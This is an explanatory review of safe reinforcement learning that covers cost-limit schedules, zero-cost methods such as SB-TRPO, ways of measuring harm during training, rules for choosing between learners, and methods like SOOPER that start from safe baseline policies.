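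In one grid task, an agent must cross at least five river cells to reach its goal and may enter no more than five. With the limit fixed at five, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both failed to find the crossing and learned to stay at the start. Both found it when the limit began higher and gradually tightened, because the agent could first reach the goal by an inefficient route and then shorten it.

In a second grid, the agent may enter only one river cell but can walk around the water. The same schedules were harmful here because the agents learned to cross the river while that was still allowed and kept crossing after the limit tightened. Agents trained with CPO or PPO-Lagrangian under the strict limit from the start learned to walk around the water.

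Shperberg and colleagues therefore made the schedule depend on the agent's progress. It compares average reward and cost over two successive periods. Once both have settled, the schedule lowers the cost limit if the policy meets the current one. Otherwise, it adds randomness to the agent's actions to help it find a different policy. With this version, both algorithms solved the second grid.

They then tested the schedules on three tasks with a simulated car, using relaxed limits for the first 95% of training and the final limit for the rest. The progress-based schedule improved PPO-Lagrangian's final return by 40% to 900%, and CPO's by 15% to 80%. A 900% gain means the return without the schedule was a tenth as high, so PPO-Lagrangian had learned very little on that task. Policies trained with PPO-Lagrangian met the final limit. Those trained with CPO often exceeded it, with or without a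 schedule, so CPO's gains do not show what a policy within the limit could achieve.

These schedules assume that early harm matters little, but they can still account for it. If the limit falls in a straight line and the agent keeps to it, the average cost per episode is halfway between d_t and d_d. An operator who can accept a total training cost of 50,000 over 1,000 episodes (an average of 50) and wants a final limit of 25 can therefore start at 75. For CPO, Shperberg and colleagues prove a bound of this form with an extra term for each update that overshoots. That term contains 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99, so the guarantee can be much weaker than the simple calculation.

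An earlier method allows early violations without capping their total. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives CPO an extra cost allowance that shrinks towards zero during training. The allowance mostly loosens the constraint when an update makes unsafe actions less likely, and it tightens it when an update makes them more likely. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, the early returns and costs were close to those of an algorithm with no cost limit. The cost then gradually fell to the limit.

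In another of their tests, a four-legged robot had a cost limit close to what an unconstrained learner incurred, so the limit should have made little difference. Several constrained algorithms still ended with much lower returns than the unconstrained one, while the method with the extra allowance eventually matched it. This is further evidence that a constraint can harm learning even when it permits a good final policy. The allowance did have a drawback, however. When Xu and colleagues compared the full method with versions that had parts removed, the full method had much higher returns but slightly higher costs.

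*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2025) adjusts the cost limit to what the agent can already do. In the tasks it considers, the agent earns an episode's reward only if the episode's total cost stays within the limit. Under the final limit, an agent early in training may earn nothing, which gives the algorithm no indication of how to improve. The method therefore chooses a limit as close to the final one as it can while the current policy still earns a set average reward.

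Suppose the final limit is 5 and the agent makes ten attempts. Five reach the goal, with costs of 8, 12, 15, 20 and 30, and each success is worth 1 point. None would count under the final limit. If the method requires an average of 0.2 points per attempt, it sets the limit at 12, so the successes with costs of 8 and 12 count. The algorithm makes attempts like these more likely, and the method can then lower the limit. Tzannetos and colleagues apply this to language models as well as simulated agents. For a language model, the cost is the length of its written reasoning, so exceeding the limit early in training wastes computing time but causes no physical harm.

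### Limits that start strict and loosen

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach with a method called Simmer, which starts with a strict cost limit and raises it to the final value. They had noticed that learners with lower limits usually had smaller bursts of cost early in training. They hypothesized that a policy can quickly learn to avoid extremely unsafe actions, so it should do that before it gets more freedom.

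Lowering the limit to its final value during training permits much more harm than raising it to that value. In a 1,000-episode run with a final limit of 25, a straight-line schedule that starts at 100 permits a total cost of 62,500, while a constant limit permits 25,000. One of Simmer's schedules raises the limit from 10 to 25 in steps of 5, which permits 17,500 if each step lasts equally long. A learner may exceed any of these totals, because the algorithm only aims to meet the limits. Sootla and colleagues say that an initial burst of violations is inevitable with their approach, because the agent starts without knowing what is dangerous.

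Simmer also gives the agent a running count of its remaining cost budget. This matters when two routes through a hazard cross. Each route may be safe if the agent follows it to the end, while switching from one to the other at the crossing would exceed the limit. Without this count, the agent can't determine whether switching would exceed the limit, because that depends on the cost it has already incurred.

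On simulated robot tasks, Simmer's final returns were similar to those of a PID-controlled learner with a fixed limit, and its cost per step over training was lower. But the two methods differed in both the schedule and the information given to the agent. On a simpler pendulum swing-up task, the budget count alone nearly eliminated violations of the average limit, so the schedule could improve little. Mani and colleagues suggest that such a count is less useful when a single accident exhausts the budget, because the count then doesn't change until the accident happens.

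Simmer is designed to reduce harm from the first episode, but this slows learning. Sootla and colleagues attribute the slowdown to learning a series of safe policies instead of one. The method also assumes that the agent can solve the task at every limit on the schedule. In the grid with five river cells to cross, a limit of 1 rules out every route to the goal, so the agent could only learn to stay put. A strict starting limit makes sense when a safe, modest policy can improve in small steps, but it can keep the agent from learning the task if the agent has to pass through danger before it can discover anything useful.

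### When the cost limit is zero

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that no positive cost limit is acceptable where any cost means catastrophe, as when a robot collides with a person. A limit of zero breaks the usual Lagrangian update, because cost can never be below the limit and so the Lagrange multiplier can never fall. With the four costs from the earlier table and a limit of zero, the multiplier would climb from 0.001 to 4.201 and stay there even if the agent never caused harm again. The multiplier equals its starting value plus the step size times the total cost measured so far, so an agent that does a lot of harm early in training is left with a high multiplier permanently.

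CPO gets stuck for another reason. When its policy exceeds the cost limit, it takes recovery steps that reduce cost and ignore reward. These steps often lead to an extremely cautious policy. Once the policy has no cost, CPO allows only changes that keep the cost at zero, but improving an extremely cautious policy usually means accepting some cost for a while.

SB-TRPO avoids separate recovery steps. Like CPO, it allows only a small change to the policy in each update. Within that limit, it calculates the step that would raise reward the most and the step that would cut cost the most. It then mixes the two so that the update achieves at least a fixed share, β, of the largest possible cut in cost. Kanwar and colleagues use a β of 0.75. With β set to 1, SB-TRPO behaves like CPO.

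For example, suppose the cost-cutting step would lower cost by 2 and the reward step would raise it by 1. The update has to lower cost by at least 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A mixture of five-sixths of the cost-cutting step and one-sixth of the reward step does this, since 5/6 × 2 − 1/6 × 1 = 1.5. If the reward step would instead lower cost by 1.6, the algorithm takes that step alone.

Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with eleven other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, all with a limit of zero. On a difficult version of the goal task, three of the algorithms ended training as follows:

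| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost | Episodes with no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 68% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 47% |

CPO was the safest of the three, but its return was negative, which means it accomplished almost nothing. SB-TRPO earned nearly as much return as PPO-Lagrangian at less than half the cost. On a task where a one-legged robot has to obey a speed limit, however, SB-TRPO and CPO earned about the same return and neither incurred any cost.

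SB-TRPO's low cost also comes partly from having no critics, which are networks that predict future reward or cost. Adding critics on a button-pressing task raised its return from 1.9 to 5.0, but also raised its cost from 15 to 36. Removing critics from CPO had no clear effect, so their absence does not explain why SB-TRPO avoids CPO's overly cautious policies.

SB-TRPO still falls well short of its own target. At the end of training, almost a third of episodes on the goal task included some harm, as did more than half on the button task. The method also doesn't protect anyone early in training, because it requires each update to reduce cost but the first policies can be as dangerous as any untrained agent's. If a single collision would be catastrophic, the agent has to do this early learning in a simulator or start with knowledge that keeps it away from people.

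## Measuring both halves and choosing between learners

To compare two learners, an operator has to measure the training as well as the result, and every common measure leaves something out.

### One training log

Suppose a robot trains for eight episodes of 100 steps each. Every step on which it touches an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and the operator wants an average cost of at most 10 per episode.

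| Episode | Return | Cost | Longest run of costly steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 24 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | 2 |

The *final return* and *final cost* describe the policy the operator will use. Averaged over the last two episodes, they are 8.5 and 2. They exclude earlier episodes, so they would be the same even if the robot had spent the whole first episode pressed against an obstacle.

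The *training cost* is 80. This total includes every costly step but doesn't account for how long the robot trained. Dividing it by the 800 steps gives a *cost rate* of 0.1 per step, which makes runs of different lengths easier to compare. But a long run can have a low cost rate even if the robot did a lot of harm early on. If the robot trained for eight more episodes at a cost of 2 each, its training cost would rise to 96 while its cost rate fell to 0.06.

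The cost rate can also hide broken limits. A rate of 0.1 means an average of 10 costly steps per episode, which just meets the operator's limit, although the first three episodes exceeded it. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, therefore also measures only the cost above the limit. In the log, this excess is 20 + 10 + 2 = 32, an average of 4 per episode, or 40% of the limit. This measure excludes the other 48 costly steps.

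A learner that improves early has a larger *area under the learning curve*. The robot's area is the sum of its returns, 40, which averages 5 per episode. Tomilin and colleagues divide this average by the best final return of any constrained learner in the comparison, so the robot would score 0.5 if the best were 10. A learner that earned 5 in each of eight episodes would have the same area as one that earned nothing in the first four and 10 in each of the last four, although the second has a much better final policy.

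*Time to a threshold* is the amount of experience a learner needs to reach a given return. The robot first reaches a return of 7 in episode 5, after 500 steps. It reaches 9 after 700 steps but falls to 8 in the next episode. A run that never reaches the threshold has no time to include, so averaging only the successful runs makes an unreliable learner look better than it is.

None of these measures separates one long violation from many brief ones. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that staying in a forbidden area for a long time is more harmful than briefly crossing its edge, and also teaches the agent less about where the edge is. Their measure, *expected maximum consecutive cost steps* (EMCC), takes three steps:

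1. For each episode, divide the longest run of costly steps by the length of the episode.
2. Take the largest of these values in each batch of episodes that the agent collects between updates.
3. Average the results over all batches, or over one part of training.

If the robot updates its policy after every two episodes, the largest values are 0.24, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. EMCC is about 0.08 overall, 0.145 for the first half of training and 0.02 for the second.

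Eckel and colleagues tested the measure on a small navigation task with a cost limit of 5. On its hardest level, CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm that tries to limit cost in the worst episodes, had the same cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, however, EMCC was lower for CPO (0.20) than for WCSAC (0.50), while the final cost was higher for CPO (8.3) than for WCSAC (almost zero). An operator could therefore call either algorithm safer, depending on the measure used.

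A low EMCC does not show that a learner is safe. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a learned penalty to the TRPO algorithm, had the lowest value in that last third, at 0.19. It had learned a short route straight through the forbidden area, at a cost of 9 per episode. EMCC also depends on batch size. If the robot in the log updated its policy after every episode, its EMCC would be 0.06 instead of 0.08 for the same behaviour. In Eckel and colleagues' experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected at least ten episodes between updates, which tends to raise their values, while the other algorithms collected only one.

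An average of the final cost can hide a few very high-cost episodes, so *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) examines the worst 10% of test episodes separately. It could not do this for some training runs because the software had not logged the cost of each episode. If researchers save the cost of every step, they can calculate any of these measures later.

### The Safety Gym protocol

The practice of reporting final return, final cost and average cost over training together comes from Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Ray, Achiam and Amodei noted in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that researchers had no agreed way to compare harm during training. Some looked at the cost curves and preferred the one with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent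 entered a bad state.

Ray and colleagues chose the cost rate and calculated it over everything the agent does in training, not just separate tests. With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode's cost equaled the limit. They counted costs both below and above the limit because equal totals usually mean equal risk. They acknowledged that a much longer run can hide early harm in the average, and that a learner whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one.

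The ranking has two stages. First, any learner whose final policy breaks the limit ranks below every learner whose final policy meets it. Then, among those that meet it, one learner *dominates* another if it is better on either return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. The table gives the results over 18 tasks, normalized so that PPO, which ignores cost, equals 1.

| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate over training |
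|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but ranks below both Lagrangian algorithms because it went well over the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian earned a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but had a slightly higher cost rate in training, so neither is better on both measures. The difference in cost rate may not be real, because each task had only three runs and the settings were tuned by hand.

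### What papers report now

Many later papers kept the final figures in their main results but left out harm during training. In the successor to Safety Gym, Ji and colleagues give final reward and cost in their main tables and separately chart how often each algorithm's training cost was far from the limit. Kanwar and colleagues call reward and cost over the past 50 episodes "the standard metrics", and their main table lists final values. The reward and cost tables in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) also cover the end of training.

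Some recent work still treats training cost as a main result. Mani and colleagues (2025) reported it beside final success, and in *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) counted every fall. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) define the primary aim of safe exploration as keeping the total cost of training low while still learning a good policy. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) plots return and cost throughout training, so a reader can estimate the total cost, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* adds curves of cumulative regret.

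CRAX shows that final results can hide large safety violations during training. In its main tables, which compare final policies, the P3O algorithm does best by one count, earning the highest reward among safe policies in 8 of 24 cases. An appendix reports how P3O and three other algorithms performed while training on the eight easiest tasks. P3O had the best average score for area under the learning curve, but on all but one of the tasks where any of the four exceeded the safety limit, P3O exceeded it by the most. On a task that restricts a humanoid robot's speed, all four met the limit at the end, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself.

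### Three learners and the Pareto front

Suppose an operator has a final score and a count of harms during training for three learners:

- A: score 0.70, 20 harms
- B: score 0.95, 400 harms
- C: score 0.90, 150 harms

One way to choose is to set a price for each harm and subtract the total from the score.

| Price per harm | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.698 | 0.910 | 0.885 | B |
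| 0.001 | 0.680 | 0.550 | 0.750 | C |
| 0.005 | 0.600 | −1.050 | 0.150 | A |

B is best when the penalty per harm is below 0.0002, C is best between 0.0002 and about 0.0015, and A is best above that. If the operator instead sets a limit of 200 harms, B exceeds it and C scores higher than A. Only A stays within a limit of 100.

Each of the three learners can be the best choice because none dominates another. To get a higher score than A's or C's, the operator must accept more harm. Researchers call such a set of undominated options the *Pareto front*. A fourth learner with a score of 0.85 and 200 harms would not be on it, because C has a higher score and fewer harms. The operator can reject that learner without deciding what a harm is worth.

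A learner can be on the Pareto front without being the best choice at any weight on harms. Learner E, with a score of 0.75 and 100 harms, scores higher than A and causes fewer harms than C, but at every weight either A or C does better. E is the best choice only under a limit on harms that excludes C and admits E, such as 120.

The front narrows the choice less than one might hope. *RECREG* (2026) compares four algorithms on a task where a robot moves to goals among hazards:

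| Algorithm | Return | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 22.2 | 5.6% |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 19.1 | 1.1% |
| RECREG | 17.3 | 0.50% |
| AMBS | 16.7 | 0.38% |

All four are on the front, both on this task and on a harder version of it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tests algorithms on industrial planning problems, also compares them this way to avoid an arbitrary combined score, and finds that different algorithms are on different parts of the front. The front can still show whether a new method is an improvement. If Mani and colleagues' 2025 method reaches a higher return at the same training cost, as in their plots for a robot hand and a four-legged robot, it moves the front outward rather than adding another point on the existing one.

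### Price, limit or strict priority

A price makes the exchange between harm and performance explicit, and every harm counts, however few there have been. It also follows from how long the policy will be in use. Suppose the score is a win rate and the operator would give up two wins to avoid one harm. Over H later battles, each harm then costs 2/H of a win per battle. The three prices in the table correspond to 20,000, 2,000 and 400 battles. B is best beyond 10,000 battles, C from 1,300 to 10,000, and A below that. (The break-even formula also counts wins during training, which this calculation leaves out.)

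The objection is that a long enough period of use makes any number of harms acceptable, including B's 400. Ray and colleagues object on more practical grounds to using a penalty for each harm in training, because a designer cannot work out beforehand which penalty will produce the required level of safety. This objection is weaker when the operator uses the penalty to choose between finished learners, whose scores and harms are already known.

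A limit on harms is closer to how engineers write safety requirements than a penalty per harm is. Ray and colleagues argue that a safety requirement usually has a point at which it is satisfied, and that reducing harm further does not make the system meaningfully safer. Past that point, a penalty would keep giving up performance for no real gain in safety. But when fewer harms would still make the system safer, a limit can miss easy improvements. For example, under a limit of 200 harms, a learner with a score of 0.901 and 199 harms beats C, even though C causes 49 fewer harms and scores only 0.001 lower.

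A learner also may not keep to a stated limit. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) trained a version of PPO-Lagrangian on a simulated racing task with limits of 15, 25 and 35. Its cost was between about 41 and 47 each time, and its return hardly changed. There was only one run at each limit, so this shows only that such a failure can happen. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian did adapt to the same three limits, but lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward by much more than raising it to 35 increased it. A comparison at one limit therefore doesn't tell the operator how much the reward would change at a slightly different limit.

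Under a strict priority for safety, no gain in performance can compensate for a breach. This rule suits harms such as deaths, which many people would refuse to put a price on, and it doesn't require deciding how much performance would offset each harm. In its purest form, the learner with the fewest harms always wins, so A beats B and C. But a robot that never moves, with no harms and a score of zero, beats A. This is a danger in practice. On the hardest level of a CRAX task in which a six-legged robot must walk with some feet off the ground, PPO-Lagrangian met the cost limit and earned a reward of 0.0.

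Ray and colleagues' softer version, in which only the final policy has to meet the limit before anything else is compared, avoids some of this but is sensitive to tiny differences. On the easiest CRAX navigation task, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. With a limit of 25, a strict rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian first because of a 0.2 difference in cost, which could easily be chance. When Ray and colleagues compare averages across tasks, they allow for this by accepting a violation that is within noise of zero.

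### Choosing the rule before the results

The operator should choose the decision rule before seeing the scores of A, B and C, because anyone who has seen them can weight early safety against final quality in a way that makes their favourite win. Four facts about the task help the operator choose the rule.

How long the final policy will be used also determines how much weight to give the harm it causes after training. A policy that causes one harm in every 100 episodes will cause 1,000 in 100,000 episodes, more than A, B and C caused in training combined. Over a long period of use, a small difference in the final harm rate can outweigh a large difference in harms during training. The reverse is true for a short project.

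Who is harmed also matters. A penalty for damage is reasonable if only the operator's own robots could be damaged. If other people could be hurt, a separate limit for each person or group protects them better than a penalty or a limit on total harm.

Avoiding permanent harm should take strict priority, or at least the probability of such harm should have a very low limit. A penalty is enough for dents and delays. Ray and colleagues object to defining safety as the ability to undo every action, because that also rules out good irreversible actions, such as removing a tumour. The operator should therefore ask whether the harm is permanent. Where damage builds up over time, as in an overheating motor, the rule should also include a measure such as EMCC.

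Finally, an operator who knows very little about the task will find it hard to set a limit on failures, because the limit may rule out every useful policy. When Mani and colleagues trained agents with a cost limit of zero in 2025, failures were very rare but performance suffered, so they used 0.1 instead. An operator with a simulator can find such problems safely. Without a simulator, a penalty for failures has an advantage over a limit, because it always leaves the operator with a choice. If the task is likely to change soon, time to a threshold is a more useful measure than final return, which the learner may never have time to reach.

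### How tuning, seeds and budgets change the winner

Most learning algorithms have settings that people choose by trying several and keeping the best. Suppose A, B and C are the same algorithm with three different settings. Someone who tunes on final return alone will choose B, because its return is 0.05 higher than C's, even though it causes 250 more harms. The published algorithm then looks dangerous, although a safer setting was available. Researchers can avoid this by tuning with the same rule they will use for the final comparison.

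Tuning can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. On a CRAX task where a robot pushes a block to a goal, PPO-Lagrangian got a reward of 25 and FOCOPS got 50 at their usual settings. Tomilin and colleagues then lowered PPO-Lagrangian's clip setting, which limits how far the policy can change in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1. Its reward rose to 81 and its cost stayed at about 25. FOCOPS has no clip setting, and tuning its own safety settings raised its reward to 71 at best.

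Runs discarded during tuning cause harm too. If each harm lowers the result by 0.001, C beats A by 0.75 to 0.68, a lead that 70 more harms would erase. One extra tuning run with 150 harms would lower C's result to 0.60. At 150 harms per run, trying twenty settings with three runs each would cause 9,000 harms before the run that appears in the paper. In a simulator, the extra runs only take computing time, but for learning on real equipment, the total harm from training should include every run. An algorithm that works at its default settings avoids the harm from tuning, an advantage that the usual tables don't show.

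Even with fixed settings, results vary with the random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. Tomilin and colleagues trained each algorithm with 20 seeds and checked how precise the average would have been with fewer. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the average with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Ray and colleagues and Eckel and colleagues both used three seeds, so the smaller differences they report are weak evidence.

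When a few runs fail badly, the type of average used can change which algorithm ranks higher. In a one-room task from *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, the algorithm OnCRPO had a mean reward of −1.4, compared with 0.3 for SafeDSR. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, was 0.8 for OnCRPO and still 0.3 for SafeDSR. OnCRPO usually did better but sometimes failed completely. An operator who can train several policies and keep one may prefer OnCRPO if the failed runs harm nobody.

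Which learner does better can also depend on the number of training steps, as in Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft battles. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares PPO-Lagrangian with a version that also receives signals from a model trained on images and text. After one million steps, the average cost was 40 for PPO-Lagrangian and 36 for the new version, a small difference given how much the runs varied. After two million steps, the averages were 43 and 26. But when the researchers tested the policies with random actions switched off, they found no detectable difference in how often the policies ended in catastrophe.

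The averaging window is the easiest of these choices to overlook. In the robot's training log, the final cost is 3 over the last episode, 2 over the last two and 2.5 over the last four. With a limit of 2.5, the robot fails on the first window and passes on the others. A wide window also includes older policies, which makes a learner that is still improving look worse than its latest policy. Shmueli and Shperberg average their own method over its last 5,000 steps, but use wider windows for the other methods in StarCraft because those methods record results less often. In one of their robot tasks, with a limit of 25, their method had an average cost of 83 after 800,000 steps and 17 after a million.

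## Starting from prior knowledge to reduce early harm

Giving the learner some knowledge of the task before it acts can also reduce early harm. As Kosoy's two-action example shows, an agent without such knowledge may do irreversible harm with its first action. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the environment responds to actions.

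### What a safe learner has to know

Suppose a robot car has to learn the highest speed from which it can stop within 2 m, the distance to a wall. It starts with the knowledge that 1 m/s is safe and that each extra 0.1 m/s lengthens the stopping distance by at most 0.4 m. At 1 m/s it measures a stopping distance of 1 m, which leaves 1 m to spare, so 1.25 m/s must also be safe. At 1.25 m/s it needs 1.56 m, so 1.36 m/s must be safe too. By repeating this, it approaches the true limit of 1.41 m/s without ever hitting the wall.

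The car needs to know a safe first speed, because its first test could otherwise be a crash. It also needs a bound on how quickly the stopping distance grows, or it could not conclude anything about 1.1 m/s from a success at 1 m/s. Both facts have to be right. If the bound were wrongly set at 0.2 m of stopping distance for each extra 0.1 m/s, the car would try 1.5 m/s next, need 2.25 m to stop and hit the wall.

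In a larger task, a baseline policy serves the same purpose as the safe first speed. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) copy such a policy into a memory of states and actions, so the agent does not start from random behaviour. They then add small random changes to the actions to look for improvements. When the agent reaches a state too far from every state in memory, the baseline chooses the action. Without random changes, the agent would never crash, but it would never improve either. Larger changes uncover more new behaviour but make damage more likely, so the trade-off remains.

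A model of the environment can replace the bound on stopping distance if it comes with an estimate of its own error, because the agent can avoid actions whose results are uncertain. Earlier data can provide a baseline, a model or both, although Daneshmand and colleagues note that the data's coverage limits how good a policy trained only on that data can be. Designers can also write rules that block particular actions. Prior knowledge can also come from a mentor, as it does for Kosoy's agent, or from records of human play, as it did for AlphaStar.

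### How SOOPER uses a safe baseline

SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, combines a baseline policy with a model that estimates its own errors. The cost limit d applies to its behaviour during training as well as to the final policy. It works as follows:

1. The operator supplies a baseline policy, from a simulator or from earlier data. The baseline has to meet the cost limit in every version of the environment that this earlier knowledge leaves possible.
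2. The agent learns a model that predicts the next state. In practice the model is a group of neural networks, and the agent treats disagreement among them as uncertainty.
3. Before taking an action, the agent estimates the cost of taking it and then following the baseline for the rest of the episode. It makes the estimate pessimistic by adding a penalty for uncertainty at each step.
4. It adds the cost it has already incurred in this episode. If the total is below d, it takes the action. Otherwise the baseline chooses the action.
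5. After the episode, it updates the model and trains the next policy inside it.

The new policy may therefore act at step t only if

c + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

where c is the discounted cost so far and Q(s, a) is the pessimistic estimate of future cost.

For example, suppose there is no discounting, the cost limit is 10, and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. It considers a shortcut with a predicted further cost of 3 and an uncertainty penalty of 5. The total is 12, so the baseline acts instead. After more episodes, the model predicts the shortcut better and the penalty falls to 2. The total is now 9, so the agent may take the shortcut, although the shortcut is no safer than before. The set of permitted policies grows in this way, without the algorithm listing them.

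The agent must also learn when it can earn more reward without relying on the baseline. During training inside the model, an episode ends as soon as the check would hand control to the baseline, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the baseline would have earned from there. If that estimate is 5 and the agent has a permitted way to earn 8, it learns to avoid triggering the baseline. In a test without these early endings, the agent's costs stayed high on two tasks.

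SOOPER gives extra reward inside the model for visiting uncertain states. The best policy may fail the cost check at first. The agent can reduce the uncertainty penalty only by collecting relevant data, even where it expects little reward.

### What SOOPER's guarantees assume

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* proves that, with high probability, SOOPER meets the cost limit in every training episode. The limit applies to expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed it. The proof assumes normally distributed disturbances, known bounds on how sharply the environment's behaviour can change, and error estimates that contain the true values. It also assumes that from any state, not only the usual starting position, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy.

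Over N episodes, cumulative regret is at most of order Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much the agent's observations can reveal about the environment. If Γ were constant, 100 times as many episodes would cut the bound on average regret per episode to a tenth. But Γ grows with N, so the bound shows that average regret falls to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7). The proof also requires the best policy's cost to be strictly below the limit, by however small a margin.

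The regret result addresses a criticism of earlier methods, many of which guarantee a good policy only at the end of training. These methods typically first explore without regard to reward, to certify more policies as safe, and only then look for the best one. Suppose such a method earns nothing for 100 episodes and 10 in each of the next 100, for a total of 1,000. Another learner improves steadily from 5 to 10 over the same 200 episodes and earns about 1,500. Both end with a policy worth 10, so both would satisfy the same guarantee on simple regret.

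The complaint matters most when the agent does useful work while it learns, as in Bubeck and colleagues' medical trials. A few months later, several of the same researchers returned to an end-of-training guarantee in the paper by Vignola and colleagues, objecting that rewards for exploration are hard to tune. SOOPER's own results support this objection. On a task where a cart must swing up a pole, both a small and a large exploration reward led to more regret than one in between.

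### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* tests SOOPER on five simulated tasks whose dynamics differ from those in which the baseline learned. It compares SOOPER with SAILR, which also uses a backup policy, and with two standard methods for constrained tasks, CRPO and a primal-dual method. All four start from the same baseline. In five runs per task, with each cost figure averaged over 128 episodes, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on every task. Where another algorithm also met the limit, SOOPER's final return was as good or better.

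The researchers also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car makes 60 control decisions a second, and its steering and position measurements are delayed. Starting from a baseline trained in a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward over five training runs and met the cost limit throughout. It also improved on a baseline trained on 25,000 recorded steps, or about ten minutes of driving. The hardware results compare SOOPER only with its baselines, so they do not show how much reward an unconstrained learner could have reached.

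Another experiment tested separately how much the baseline helps as a safeguard and as a starting point. A simulated robot had learned to reach a goal of radius 0.3 and now had to reach one of radius 0.15. SOOPER learned this task when its new policy started as a copy of the baseline. When it used the baseline only for safety and learned the new policy from scratch, it did not learn the task within 200 episodes. A third version, which started from the baseline and used a hand-written braking rule for safety, met the cost limit but learned more slowly. Part of SOOPER's success therefore comes from starting with a policy that can already do most of the task.

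However, the baseline doesn't have to be very good. On a harder navigation task, SOOPER reached about the same final performance starting from three baselines with different levels of caution.

### Checking a policy against many possible environments

SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty because the worst environment consistent with the data is too hard to compute. Vignola and colleagues instead randomly sample a finite number of possible environments and require each policy to meet the cost limit, with a small margin, in all of them. If the limit is 10 and three sampled environments give costs of 6, 8 and 11, the policy fails, even though the average is 8.3. As data arrives, the algorithm adjusts the sampled environments to fit the data, and more policies pass.

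The safety guarantee holds only if at least one sample is close to the real environment. If each sample has a probability p of being close enough, the chance that none of the M samples is close enough is (1 − p)^M. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 299 samples when p is 1%. But p shrinks exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state. If a sample has a one-in-ten chance of being close enough on each variable, three variables require about 3,000 samples and six require about 3 million. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer samples were enough in practice, but their proof does not cover such small numbers.

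Their algorithm also requires each policy to visit enough uncertain states. If the policy with the highest predicted return does so, the agent follows it. Otherwise, the agent must give up some return to learn more. When no safe policy would provide enough new information, training ends and the algorithm outputs the best policy it can certify.

On two simulated swing-up tasks, the method met the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return. A less cautious version that checked only the average prediction broke the limit on both tasks. On the race car, starting from recorded driving data, the full method improved on its baseline and stayed safe in three training runs, while a version that used the average cost estimate had higher costs.

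### A better policy beyond an unsafe gap

A safe learner may not reach the best policy, even with more data and time. Suppose one dial controls a four-legged robot's stride, and the operator allows at most 3 falls per 100 runs.

| Stride setting | Falls per 100 runs | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 12 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 30 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 10 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.5 |

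The robot walks at low settings, stumbles at intermediate ones, and gallops at setting 7. If results at one setting provide information only about its neighbours, a safe learner that starts at setting 1 can move to 2 and then 3, but it can never certify setting 4, which is unsafe. It therefore stays at 1.0 m/s, even though setting 7 is two and a half times as fast without causing more falls.

A learner without the limit could try settings 4 to 6 for 100 runs each. It would find the gallop but fall about 52 times, compared with 6 times in 300 runs at setting 3. Whether the gallop is worth the extra falls depends on how long the robot will run and whom a fall could hurt.

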